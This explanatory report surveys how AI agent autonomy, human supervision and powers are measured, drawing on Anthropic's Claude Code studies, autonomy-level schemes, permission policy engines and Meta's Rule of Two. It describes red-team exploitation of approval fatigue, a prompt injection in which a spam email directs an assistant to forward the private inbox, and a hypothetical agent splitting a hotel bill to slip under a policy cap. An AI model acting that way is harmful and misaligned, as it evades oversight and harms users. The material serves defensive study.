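Greater reasoning effort doesn't explain the gap. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its result in the Standard harness at maximum effort. On the games that Astra solved in both setups, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and were more than three and a half times as fast.

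OpenAI had seen the same effect in July with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the gain to retaining the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations, with no change to the model. With both settings on, Sol solved all six levels of one game, whereas no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Strands Agents claims a larger jump for Claude Opus 5 using its own open-source harness, from a published 30.16% to 99.95%. The two figures may well come from different sets of games, because outsiders don't normally have access to the semi-private ones.

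The model still matters a lot. With the same Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, and only a better model can explain a difference that large. The most widely circulated comparison after Astra's launch, 99.9% against 7.8%, mixes the effects of the model and the adapter, because only Astra had the adapter. TNW admits that its own coverage repeated the comparison without that caveat.

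ARC Prize's finding that Astra took fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels could cause similar confusion. An agent that beat the baseline on nearly every level would score close to 100% or above, so the finding almost certainly comes from the runs with the adapter. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation wrote in a comment on OpenAI's launch page that the model had effectively reached human parity, but he was probably describing the model and its adapter together.

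The Standard harness also shapes the result, so the 62.7% score does not separate the model's own adaptability from outside help. The score depends on how well a model writes notes for itself as well as how well it learns a game, so a model that reasons well but takes poor notes will do badly. Human players could remember their reasoning between moves. The Standard harness still allows a fair comparison between models because it is the same for every company.

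The higher figure fits OpenAI's definition better, because agenticness is a property of a system. Shavit and colleagues observe that developers add tools and other software to language models to raise their scores on the dimensions, and they give web browsing as an aid to adaptability. On that view, an agent's memory setup is also part of what makes it adaptable. The 99.9% would then apply only to one system playing games of this kind, not to a product that runs the same model in a different harness.

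Even the higher figure covers only some of what OpenAI means by adaptability, because ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a system learns a new environment and hardly tests whether it detects a change in a familiar one. An ARC-AGI-3 player can assume from the start that everything is unfamiliar and that it should experiment. An agent that has already filed hundreds of expense claims has no such warning when the meaning of a field changes overnight, and experimenting with real claims could be expensive. Astra's adapter also scored 99.9%, which leaves the benchmark little room to distinguish it from better systems.

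The harness gap also matters for regulation. If a regulator rated the model only once, before release, a deployer could make the rating inaccurate by switching on two settings. A rating of the finished system would be more accurate, but someone would have to repeat the test whenever the deployer changed how the agent stores its reasoning, even if the model stayed the same.

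## Independent execution and human supervision

OpenAI's fourth component, independent execution, is the one about human supervision. Anthropic has timed how long its coding agent works before it stops, and other researchers have read agents' source code or classified agents by the user's role. These methods can give the same agent quite different ratings for the same work, largely because each measures something different under the name of autonomy.

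Shavit and colleagues illustrate independent execution with level 3 autonomous driving. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) summarises the car industry's scale, in which a human is still the fallback at level 3 and the system is its own fallback at level 4. The level describes both the car and the conditions in which it can drive itself. An expense-filing agent might likewise handle taxi receipts in one currency without help but need constant help with hotel bills in three currencies, and OpenAI's definition doesn't specify which expense claims count.

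The definition also combines reliability with a low need for supervision, but a more reliable agent can need more supervision. Suppose one agent files 95% of claims correctly and never asks for help, while another files 99% correctly but asks the employee about one claim in ten. The white paper has no rule for trading reliability against supervision. An assessor could fix one and measure the other, for instance by counting how many questions each agent needs to ask to file 99% of claims correctly.

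Microsoft's "autonomy" doesn't include reliability, so an agent that files every claim incorrectly still counts as autonomous if it does so without asking anyone. Google's principle of well-defined human controllers doesn't rate agents, but two of the questions that Díaz and colleagues put to developers would help an assessor. One is whether the agent acts immediately or at times when the user may not be there to oversee it, and the other is how much autonomy it has in making plans and choosing between them.

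Anthropic tries to balance human control with agent autonomy. Its Claude apps let users set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so an agent can read a calendar freely but must ask before it sends an invitation. The company also trains its models to pause in ambiguous situations. An agent that stopped at every question would lose most of the autonomy that makes it useful, but one that never stopped would risk misreading what the user wanted. If the right amount of human involvement lies between these extremes, a scale that rewards agents for needing as little involvement as possible will sometimes penalise good behaviour. The expense-filing agent, for example, loses marks for asking about the hotel cap even if it was right to ask. Shavit and colleagues themselves suggest training agents to request clarification when they are unsure of the user's goals.

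### What an agent could do, may do and does

Autonomy can mean a capacity, a permission or a practice, and each needs its own measurement. The expense-filing agent might be able to process a whole trip's expenses correctly nine times out of ten. The company might let it file only claims under $100 without confirmation, and a cautious employee might check every claim anyway. Each of the three can change while the other two stay the same. A better model raises the capacity, a new setting changes the permission, and the employee might check fewer claims in a busy week.

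OpenAI defines independent execution by what a system can achieve, which makes it a capacity. METR's time horizons also measure capacity. Google's confirmation requirement instead restricts what a system is permitted to do. Shavit and colleagues suggest another restriction on permission, to prevent agents from accidentally running too long. The deployer makes the agent "time out" periodically until a human reviews its work and reauthorises it. A developer can test capacity and set permissions before release, but can observe how independently the system runs in practice only once people use it.

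### How people supervise Claude Code

The most detailed evidence on practice comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published on 18 February 2026. It draws on data from Claude Code and the public API. Claude Code is Anthropic's own coding agent, so the company can follow whole sessions. The public API, through which other companies' software calls Claude, covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic cannot reliably link one request to the next. It therefore analysed a random sample of 998,481 individual API tool calls in isolation. Claude classified the sessions and tool calls because privacy constraints stop Anthropic's staff from reading the underlying data.

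Anthropic measured the length of each turn in Claude Code, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

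The rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic argues that better models alone would have produced sharp jumps at each launch, and that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements probably contributed. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because the company plotted a seven-day average, which blurs any jump, and users who switch to a new model gradually would blur it further.

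After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests that this happened because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people returning from holiday may have replaced hobby projects with more tightly defined work. The first reason reveals a weakness of the measure, since new users can lower it even if no model changes and existing users behave as before. If a thousand out of a million turns last more than 45 minutes, the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes. If new users then add a million short turns, the longest 0.1% is now two thousand turns, and the percentile falls to the length of the two-thousandth longest.

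Speed affects turn length too. Anthropic offers a fast mode that generates output 2.5 times as quickly, so ten minutes of pure generation would take four minutes. The agent would do the same work with the same supervision but appear less autonomous. Subagents, which divide a job among several copies of the model working in parallel, also shorten turns.

#### Why 42 minutes and five hours don't conflict

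METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, the length of task it can complete with 50% reliability, at nearly five hours. Anthropic reports that the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasts about 42 minutes, but warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. METR's figure is how long the task takes a human, not how long the model runs. METR also tests agents with no human interaction and no real-world consequences, whereas Claude Code pauses for feedback and its users interrupt it.

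Even so, Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise. Some better evidence for this comes from its own staff. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These figures suggest that people could safely step in less often than before, but not that they still step in too often. A 50% success rate is also a poor reason to leave an agent unsupervised. The same model's horizon was far shorter at 80% success, so some of the overhang may exist because people are prudent.

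#### Approvals, interruptions and questions

By default, Claude Code requires the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions switched to fully automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%. Interruptions also became more common with experience, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. According to Anthropic, this is because newcomers check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong.

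The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* put it less favourably, saying that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the data, because the intervention rate nearly doubled, but only from one turn in twenty to one in eleven. Turns without an intervention are harder to interpret, because a user who watched closely and was satisfied leaves the same record as one who wasn't watching. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more human input. Users who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to continue, so they may have been more trusting from the start.

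The API data show less human involvement in harder work. Claude judged that a human was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls for the simplest goals, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler. These are upper estimates. Anthropic checked the classifications and found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, but was nearly always right when it reported no involvement.

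Claude also limits how long it works alone by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops) or to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%). Only 11% of stops were for approval or confirmation. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, so the number of questions doesn't measure how well it judges its own uncertainty.

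#### Scores for risk and autonomy

Anthropic also had Claude score each sampled tool call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk of 1 means that nothing bad would follow from an error, and 10 means that substantial harm could. Low autonomy means that the agent appears to follow explicit instructions, and high autonomy that it operates independently. The researchers grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores:

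| Cluster of tool calls | Mean risk | Mean autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building backdoors to steal access keys, disguised as ordinary software features | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Routine checks that a system is working | 1.1 | 8.0 |

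Autonomy isn't a reliable measure of risk, since a system check is about as autonomous as the theft of access keys but far less risky. Most tool calls were low-risk, and Claude judged only 0.8% of them irreversible. It found at least one kind of safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement, in 80% of calls and some human involvement in 73%. Software engineering made up nearly half of all calls, so these averages are weak evidence about medicine or finance.

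The scores are weaker evidence than the turn lengths. Anthropic set no rigid criteria for each score and relied on Claude's general judgment, so it recommends using the scores only to compare actions. Anthropic also could not tell whether the cryptocurrency trades took place, and it believes many of the apparent data thefts were security tests. A human may also later review the output of an agent that looks unsupervised from the API.

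#### A developer measuring its own product

Anthropic studied its own product, chose the metrics, and used its own model for much of the classification. The company benefits if readers conclude that experienced users rightly trust Claude, or if they accept its claim that laws requiring a human to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". But it also published several findings that complicate its conclusions, including the decline after mid-January and the overestimates of human involvement. No other source has comparable data on so many sessions.

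Outsiders can check some of this. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines usage records from Claude Code with productivity data from GitHub, and defines a turn as a run of consecutive interactions bounded by human input. The measurement therefore doesn't depend on Anthropic, although Jellyfish's dataset is also proprietary. Nobody outside Anthropic has equivalent access to the API traffic.

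A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined who makes the decisions, which turn lengths don't show. It analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, using a classifier to list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to Claude or the user. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each prompt set off about ten actions overall, about eight when users kept control of execution and 16 when Claude took control of planning. An agent can thus have a lot of freedom over how to do a job but little over which job to do, and a single autonomy score would average the two.

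Both the turn lengths and this division of decisions come from interactive sessions. The second study excludes non-interactive use, which Anthropic acknowledges is a substantial share of activity. An agent that runs every night on a timer has nobody to interrupt it, so the data omit some of the cases with the least human supervision.

### Reading autonomy from the code

Usage data exist only after release, and usually only the developer has them. Cihon and colleagues wanted a method that avoids both problems and doesn't require running a possibly dangerous agent. They inspect the orchestration code, which passes messages between the model, its tools and the user, and score five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy. The two impact attributes are which actions the agent can take and how far its environment confines it. The other three cover oversight, meaning how freely agents interact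 with one another, whether a human is in the loop, and whether anyone can observe what the system does.

The researchers tried the method on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents. AutoGen's setting for human input has three values. An agent set to "always" seeks input after every step, one set to "terminate" continues until it receives a command to stop, and one set to "never" doesn't wait for a human once it has started. A rater can find this setting in the code within minutes. Seven of the ten scored "higher" for the human-in-the-loop attribute. Eight scored "higher" for actions, mostly because they could run arbitrary code.

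Three researchers scored every application. Cihon and colleagues report their agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which compares the agreement observed, P, with the agreement expected by chance, C:

κ = (P − C) / (1 − C)

A kappa of 0 means that the raters agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means that they always agree. Overall kappa was 0.64. If chance alone would produce agreement 40% of the time, that corresponds to actual agreement of about 78%. The figures for each attribute varied widely:

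| Attribute | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Interaction between agents | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | 0.65 |
| Environment | 0.60 |
| Observability | 0.47 |
| Actions | 0.30 |

The raters agreed fairly well on whether the agent consults a human. They agreed poorly on what it can do, because developers often add their own tools or a second framework. If chance agreement is again 40%, a kappa of 0.30 means that raters agree only 58% of the time. The pilot was small, with ten applications and three raters. The raters came from the research team, so outside raters might agree less.

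Scorers can agree on a score that is wrong. Cihon and colleagues describe two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, as each having one subagent that involves a human, while the subagents that do the work run without one. The scoring key assigns mixed settings like these to the middle category, but the agreed scores put Dream Team in the highest category for this attribute and GraphRAG in the lowest. The "always" setting isn't entirely reliable either, because if the developer has configured an automatic reply, the agent may continue after a delay when nobody responds.

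The researchers also raise a problem that better raters wouldn't solve, which is how to compare an agent that asks for approval after every mouse click with one that asks only after trying several ways of finding information. They don't know which is more autonomous, and suggest that the answer depends on what kind of action follows the approval.

### Levels based on the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. They treat it as a choice that developers make separately from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a simple program that runs calculations in the background all day has high autonomy. They distinguish five levels:

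| Level | User's role | Who does what | Control the product must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans, and the agent helps on request | Planning by the user; invocation or approval before actions |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan, delegate and carry out tasks | Transfer of control in both directions; a shared view of progress |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does most of the planning and work, and consults the user | A way to give detailed feedback, beyond simple approval |
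| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when it is stuck or faces a risky action | Approval of consequential actions, on conditions the user can adjust |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can watch | An emergency off switch |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with a single request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. At level 2 the user edits the agent's plan directly. At level 3 the user asks for changes and the agent rewrites the plan. At level 4 the agent displays the plan but doesn't ask for comments. Because these differences are visible in a product's interface, the levels are easier to apply than a vague scale of independence.

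Two features of the scheme limit its use as a measure of human supervision. First, a "user" can be another AI agent, so an agent could operate at level 2, with constant collaboration, and involve no human at all. Second, the test Feng and colleagues propose doesn't quite match their definition. In their "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts tasks alone and counts as level 5 if it succeeds often enough. If it fails, the assessor adds approvals and rejections, then consultation, and so on until it passes. This procedure measures the least help the agent needs, which is closer to a capacity than to a design decision. An agent built to consult users but able to manage without them might rate as level 5 on the test and level 3 by design. Feng and colleagues present the procedure as a sketch, report no trial of it, and don't test whether independent raters would assign the same levels.

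#### The levels applied to products

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the levels to products on the market. It documented 30 widely used agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio, as of 31 December 2025. To be included, an agent needed at least level 2 autonomy. The index equates this with other researchers' definition of a system that performs most tasks independently but relies on a person for critical decisions. The match is loose, because at Feng and colleagues' level 2 the user and the agent share the planning and the work, and the agent does most of both only at level 3.

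The index records 45 fields for each agent, including its autonomy level and approval requirements. Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents, websites, demonstrations and corrections from the companies, though only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments on their entries. The researchers ran no experiments on the agents' behaviour. For products that let customers build their own agents, they assessed the most capable version a customer could readily configure. Their ratings therefore describe what a product permits according to public information, not how a particular customer uses it.

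Annotators had discrepancies in 37 of 1,350 fields, or 2.7%, but this rate is not comparable with Cihon and colleagues' kappa. The fields include release dates and prices, which leave little room for disagreement. Also, one annotator filled in each field and at least one other reviewed it, and a reviewer who sees an answer is more likely to accept it than to arrive at it alone. The overall rate therefore does not measure how often two people would independently choose the same autonomy level.

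### Forty actions, three kinds of approval

A worked example shows how far the methods diverge. An employee gives the expense-filing agent twelve receipts. For each one the agent reads the photograph, chooses a category and enters the claim, which makes 36 actions. It then opens the expense policy, checks the total, submits the report and emails a confirmation, for a total of 40. Suppose that every action takes 15 seconds, that the agent makes no mistakes and that it never asks a question. The employee could supervise the job in three ways:

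- Approval of each action: the employee clicks 40 times and takes five seconds over each click. The job lasts 13 minutes and 20 seconds, and the agent never works for more than 15 seconds without a click.
- Approval of the plan: the agent lists its intended steps and the employee approves the list once. It then works for 10 minutes alone. Claude Code offers a version of this called Plan Mode, in which the user can also edit the plan and intervene later. Anthropic introduced it because users sometimes tune out repeated prompts.
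- Automatic approval: the employee starts the job and the agent works for 10 minutes.

The methods would record roughly the following:

| Method | Each action approved | Plan approved once | Automatic approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: turn length | 15 seconds or 13 minutes 20 seconds | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Anthropic: fully automatic approval | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Cihon and colleagues: human in the loop | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
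| Feng and colleagues: user's role | Partly level 1, partly level 4 | Level 2 or 3 | Between levels 4 and 5 |
| Feng and colleagues: assisted evaluation | Level 4 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
| Staufer and colleagues: index entry | One entry for the product | The same entry | The same entry |

The first run's turn length depends on whether a permission prompt ends the turn. Under Anthropic's definition, a turn ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, and a routine permission prompt isn't clearly any of these. If it counts as a question, the longest turn is 15 seconds. If it doesn't, the turn includes the time the employee spends clicking, and the most closely supervised run looks the most autonomous of the three. Turn length also doesn't distinguish plan approval from automatic approval, since the agent works alone for ten minutes in both.

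The user's role is ambiguous too. Approval before every action is a level 1 control, but here the agent does the planning, which the user does at level 1. Plan approval is level 2 if the employee can edit the plan and take over, and level 3 if they can only request changes. Automatic approval lacks the sign-off on consequential actions that level 4 requires, but it isn't quite level 5 if the employee can still interrupt and redirect the agent.

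In the assisted evaluation, an agent with an enforced approval step would stall in the first round and pass in the second, when a person could click to approve its actions. It would get level 4 whether it needed one click or forty. The agent did the same 40 actions correctly in all three runs, and the clicks did not improve its work, so its independent execution in OpenAI's sense, a capacity, was the same throughout. Most of the differences in the table come from the permissions and from how each method counts a click.

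### Approval without supervision

None of these records shows whether the employee read anything. Suppose the agent again splits a hotel bill in two to get under the nightly cap. An employee who approves each action sees two ordinary claims, perhaps several clicks apart. An employee who approves only the plan sees "enter the hotel bill", because the agent wrote the plan before the bill was rejected. Either employee could miss the policy breach, and the log would still show that a human approved the work.

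After twelve months of red-team exercises against deployed agents, Microsoft reported that bypassing human approval was the failure its testers exploited most consistently. In some cases, people had tired of repeated approval requests. In others, each step looked too minor to need review, but the combined result was harmful. Several attacks ran from start to finish with no human action after someone started the agent.

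Microsoft's finding shows that an assessor can't assume a system is supervised just because it has an approval step. Such an attack would not have changed a setting of "always" in the code, a level 4 rating or an index entry that lists an approval requirement. The finding doesn't show how often approval fails in ordinary use, because the post gives no failure rate or count of the systems tested, and red teams deliberately look for weaknesses.

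The finding partly supports Anthropic's objection to mandatory approval of every action, since frequent requests contribute to the fatigue that attackers exploit. It doesn't show that Anthropic's preferred alternative, in which users monitor an agent and interrupt when necessary, works better. Those users can lose concentration too, and an interruption rate of 9% doesn't measure how many errors they miss. Neither company has published a comparison of how many harmful actions people catch under each arrangement.

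Some improvements to approval steps are concrete enough to inspect. Microsoft recommends splitting combined actions before asking for approval, and basing each request on the underlying tool calls rather than the agent's own description. It also recommends fixed rules for when the agent must ask, and monitoring for unusual patterns of requests. In 2023, Shavit and colleagues worried that approvals would become a "rubber stamp", especially when a user has to make many decisions quickly. They suggested minimum review times as a remedy, but a user can wait out the timer without reading the request.

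They left open how to evaluate whether human oversight is meaningful. An assessor could test this directly by planting known errors among the requests and counting how many the reviewer rejects. If the reviewer approves 18 of 20 planted errors, the catch rate is 10%, even though the log contains a human decision for every action. The assessor would also have to count the correct actions the reviewer rejects, since a reviewer who refused everything would catch every error. The result would apply only to those reviewers using that interface at that workload, so a deployer who doubled the number of requests would have to repeat the test.

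## Limited powers: permissions, reach and reversibility

Google's second principle is that agent powers must have limitations, such as a spending limit, which caps the loss even if an employee approves a bad payment without reading it. Díaz and colleagues count both actions, such as deleting, and resources, such as the finance team's shared drive, as powers. An agent that can delete files only in an empty test folder can do little damage. An agent that can only read the payroll database can't change anyone's salary, but it could leak everyone's.

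Chuvakin (2025) makes a similar distinction for Google Cloud in *AI agent security*. An agent's "agency" is the raw power it holds, and its "scope" is the area in which it can use that power. The developer of the expense-filing agent could reduce its agency by removing the tool that submits claims, or reduce its scope by restricting it to one employee's claims. "Agency" is an awkward word for this, because Chuvakin also uses it for an AI system's ability to think, plan and act with limited human oversight. This second meaning is close to OpenAI's agenticness, which doesn't measure powers.

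### What Google's principle requires

Under Google's principle, a research agent should not be able to modify financial accounts. To enforce such limits, someone must be able to set the agent's maximum permissions, and the system must hold the agent to them. An instruction in the model's prompt is not enough, because the model can misread it and an attacker can override it. The limits also depend on the ban on agents widening their own permissions. Without it, an agent that can create user accounts could create one with more access than its own and log in to it.

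Díaz and colleagues go beyond ordinary least privilege by requiring an agent's permissions to change with the user's current request. Under ordinary least privilege, the agent has a fixed minimum set of permissions that covers its whole job. If that job includes tidying folders, the agent can delete files even while it writes a poem. Díaz and colleagues would disallow deletion during creative writing. They consider a fixed minimum too loose for agents, which make reasoning errors and may work in environments without clear boundaries.

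However, Díaz and colleagues don't specify what identifies the current task. If the language model does, an attacker who misleads it may also obtain wider permissions. If conventional software does, its programmers must list the possible tasks and the permissions for each, which is hard for a general-purpose agent. A fixed maximum is also easier to inspect, because an assessor can read it in the agent's settings. To inspect task-dependent permissions, the assessor has to sample requests and judge what each one needed.

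OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, treats stopping an agent and revoking its authority as separate operations. Ending a task may leave a working access token with another service, and cancelling a credential doesn't stop work already in progress. An assessor could test revocation by withdrawing access halfway through a job and then retrying an action with every token the agent had received or passed on. OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials, which limit the damage from a missed token because it soon expires.

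### A purchase in the policy engine

Díaz and colleagues illustrate enforcement with a spending limit. Suppose an agent under this limit wants to buy an office chair:

1. The agent calls its purchase tool and supplies the price.
2. The policy engine intercepts the request before the shop receives it.
3. The engine compares the price with its rules. Above $500 it blocks the purchase, and between $100 and $500 it asks the user to confirm. Below $100 it lets the purchase through, which Díaz and colleagues imply but don't state.
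4. The engine enforces the result, whatever the model's reasons for wanting the chair.

The rule is easy to check because the engine works outside the model and gives the same result every time. A tester can send the engine requests for $99, $100, $500 and $501 and compare the results with the rule, without running the model. Even an agent under an attacker's complete control couldn't use that tool to buy a $501 chair.

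The rule limits each purchase but not the total, so an agent could buy ten $99 chairs for $990 without asking anyone. It could also sign up for a $45 monthly subscription, which costs $540 a year. A developer could close these gaps with a daily limit and a rule for recurring payments, since Google's policy engines can take earlier actions into account. Both additions would be about as easy to test as the original rule.

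Such rules are much harder to write for everything an agent does, because most actions have no number equivalent to a purchase's price. Díaz and colleagues describe comprehensive policies for large sets of actions as complex and difficult to scale. The number of cases grows quickly once a rule depends on what the agent did before. With 50 tools, there are 2,500 possible two-step sequences, not counting the different ways the agent could use each tool.

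Rules also miss context. Díaz and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a document and then sends an email. A simple rule would treat the email the same way whether it contained a summary the user asked for or private data going to an attacker. A narrower rule could require approval for outside emails after the agent has processed data from a known suspicious source, but it wouldn't cover a source that nobody suspects. The spending limit would likewise block a $600 hotel room for a stranded employee but allow a $90 gift card for a fraudster.

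Google therefore adds a second layer of defences, which uses AI models to assess what the agent is doing. These include guard models, usually small ones trained to recognise signs of an attack, and models that estimate whether a plan will have bad results. They can take more context into account than the first layer, but Díaz and colleagues concede that novel attacks can still get past them and that they may fail unpredictably. This also makes them harder to test than the first layer.

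Bryan and colleagues at Microsoft recommend fixed controls on which tools and data an agent can use in certain circumstances. They add that developers have to weigh these controls against the value of unconstrained access, and that the right trade-off depends on the system's context.

### Limits in the other documents

Shavit and colleagues propose barring agents from some actions entirely, such as controlling weapons. The developer could build such limits into the model, the deployer could build them into the surrounding software, and users could set their own. The paper also suggests periodic time-outs, which limit how much an agent does between reviews. If an agent takes an action every 15 seconds, a time-out after half an hour stops it after 120 actions. That would contain an agent stuck in a loop, but it wouldn't prevent a disastrous bank transfer, which takes only one action.

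They also warn that hard-coded restrictions may become less effective as systems become more agentic. An agent that is barred from an action but allowed to send email could persuade someone else to take that action. They therefore suggest limiting the agent's contact with the outside world to monitored channels and running it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. They doubt that current sandboxes would contain highly capable agents. If they are right, a more capable model can have more power in practice even with the same permissions.

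Anthropic's limits depend on the product. Claude Code has read-only permissions by default, according to Anthropic's framework. It can read files without asking in the folder where the user starts it, but it needs approval to modify code or systems. Users can grant lasting permission for routine tasks. Claude uses outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created for connecting agents to tools. Users can grant access to information once or permanently, and a company's administrators can decide which services its staff may connect.

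On Anthropic's developer platform, built-in agent tools default to "always allow", so they run without asking for approval unless the developer changes the policy. Tools from MCP servers, the programs that make outside tools available to agents, default to "always ask", which prevents a tool added to a server later from running without approval. A regulator who asked whether Anthropic's agents request approval by default would therefore get different answers for different products, and even for different tools in one product.

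Anthropic's permission system also includes a maximum that users can't raise. According to Anthropic, when an organisation sets a connected tool to "ask", the software requires confirmation for every call, even if the user has a rule that allows the tool or is in a mode that otherwise bypasses permission checks. In another mode, which never prompts the user, the software denies the call instead. An assessor could confirm this in a few minutes by setting conflicting rules and calling the tool.

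A sandbox could replace many of these individual approvals, since it prevents dangerous actions without asking anyone. However, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because somebody has to configure each new capability. Google has much the same problem with policy engines.

Microsoft's "environment interaction" has no degrees, so it covers both the expense-filing agent and one that runs a company's bank accounts. Bryan and colleagues list two failures that come closer to Google's principle, "incorrect permissions" and "excessive agency", and class both as security failures that also occur in other AI systems. But an assessor must decide how much power an agent should have before calling a permission incorrect or the agent's power excessive.

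Bryan and colleagues recommend isolating an agent so that it can interact only with the parts of its environment that its intended function requires. A developer might limit the data the agent can access, restrict it to certain buttons in an interface, or put a physical barrier around a robot.

### High agenticness, few powers

None of OpenAI's four components of agenticness measures a system's powers. An agent that redesigned a multinational company's tax affairs might rate very highly on all four if it worked through the law of twelve countries, adapted when a treaty changed and needed no help for days. Its powers could still be limited to reading documents and handing over a report. A simple script that pays every invoice in a folder each night has almost no agenticness, but it could move millions of dollars to the wrong account.

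A rating of agenticness overlaps somewhat with an inventory of an agent's powers. Shavit and colleagues count the use of several outside tools towards environmental complexity, and an agent can't achieve the goal of booking a flight without some means of paying for it. But the rating can't substitute for the inventory. Chan and colleagues' directness of impact comes closer, because it concerns a system's effects on the world.

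In *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Merlin Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, explicitly separates an agent's powers from the other dimensions of agency. Stein attributes an agent's autonomy to how someone configures it, and its goal complexity to the underlying model and its memory. Its tools determine its "action space", the set of actions it can take in the world. An agent with only reasoning tools could still deceive its user, but it couldn't carry out a harmful plan by itself. For the tax agent, this means the main danger is a bad report that somebody acts on.

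### Low, medium and high

Existing attempts to grade powers mostly rate tools rather than agents. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* advises product and engineering teams to rate every tool as low, medium or high risk. The rating depends on factors such as whether the tool can write as well as read, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. A high rating can trigger an automatic check or send the action to a human.

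OpenAI gives no cut-offs between the ratings and no rule for combining the four factors. A tool that looks up any employee's salary is read-only and moves no money, but it needs a privileged account, and nobody can undo a leak. A tool that pays for parking, up to $10 at a time, has write access and spends money, but it can do very little harm. A rater who cares most about changes to data might rate the parking tool higher, while one who cares about privacy would do the opposite.

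The ratings also apply to a tool rather than to each use of it, so a refund tool gets the same rating whether it returns $5 or $5,000. OpenAI partly addresses this by recommending human oversight for sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes actions, including "large refunds", but it doesn't specify how large. It also recommends this oversight only until confidence in the agent's reliability grows. A new agent could therefore need a human's approval for a refund that an established agent with the same powers could issue alone.

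A company could make the scheme repeatable by writing its own cut-offs. It might rate a tool "high" if the tool can spend more than $500 or send customer data outside the company. Two raters there would then usually agree, but another company could set the spending cut-off at $5,000, so "high" would mean different things at the two companies.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) replaces grades with a yes/no test for combinations of powers. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have no more than two of these properties in a session:

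- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change the state of something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must either start a new session with an empty context or work under supervision, such as human approval. The rule restricts only this one of the eight possible combinations. Meta adapted the idea from a similarly named policy for Chromium, the open-source browser project, and from Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta".

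Meta's main example is an email assistant that receives a spam message. Hidden instructions in the message tell it to gather the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The attack needs all three properties, so removing any one prevents it. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, run in a test environment with no private data, or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a human checks the draft.

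The expense-filing agent also has all three. A receipt can contain hidden instructions, the agent can see the employee's financial records, and it enters claims. Under the rule, it would need supervision or a redesign.

An agent can sometimes change its combination partway through a session. In Meta's example, an agent starts with A and C so that it can use the internet, then loses the ability to communicate when it gains access to internal systems. The switch works in only one direction because the agent may already have read an attacker's instructions, and restoring communication would complete the combination the rule is meant to prevent.

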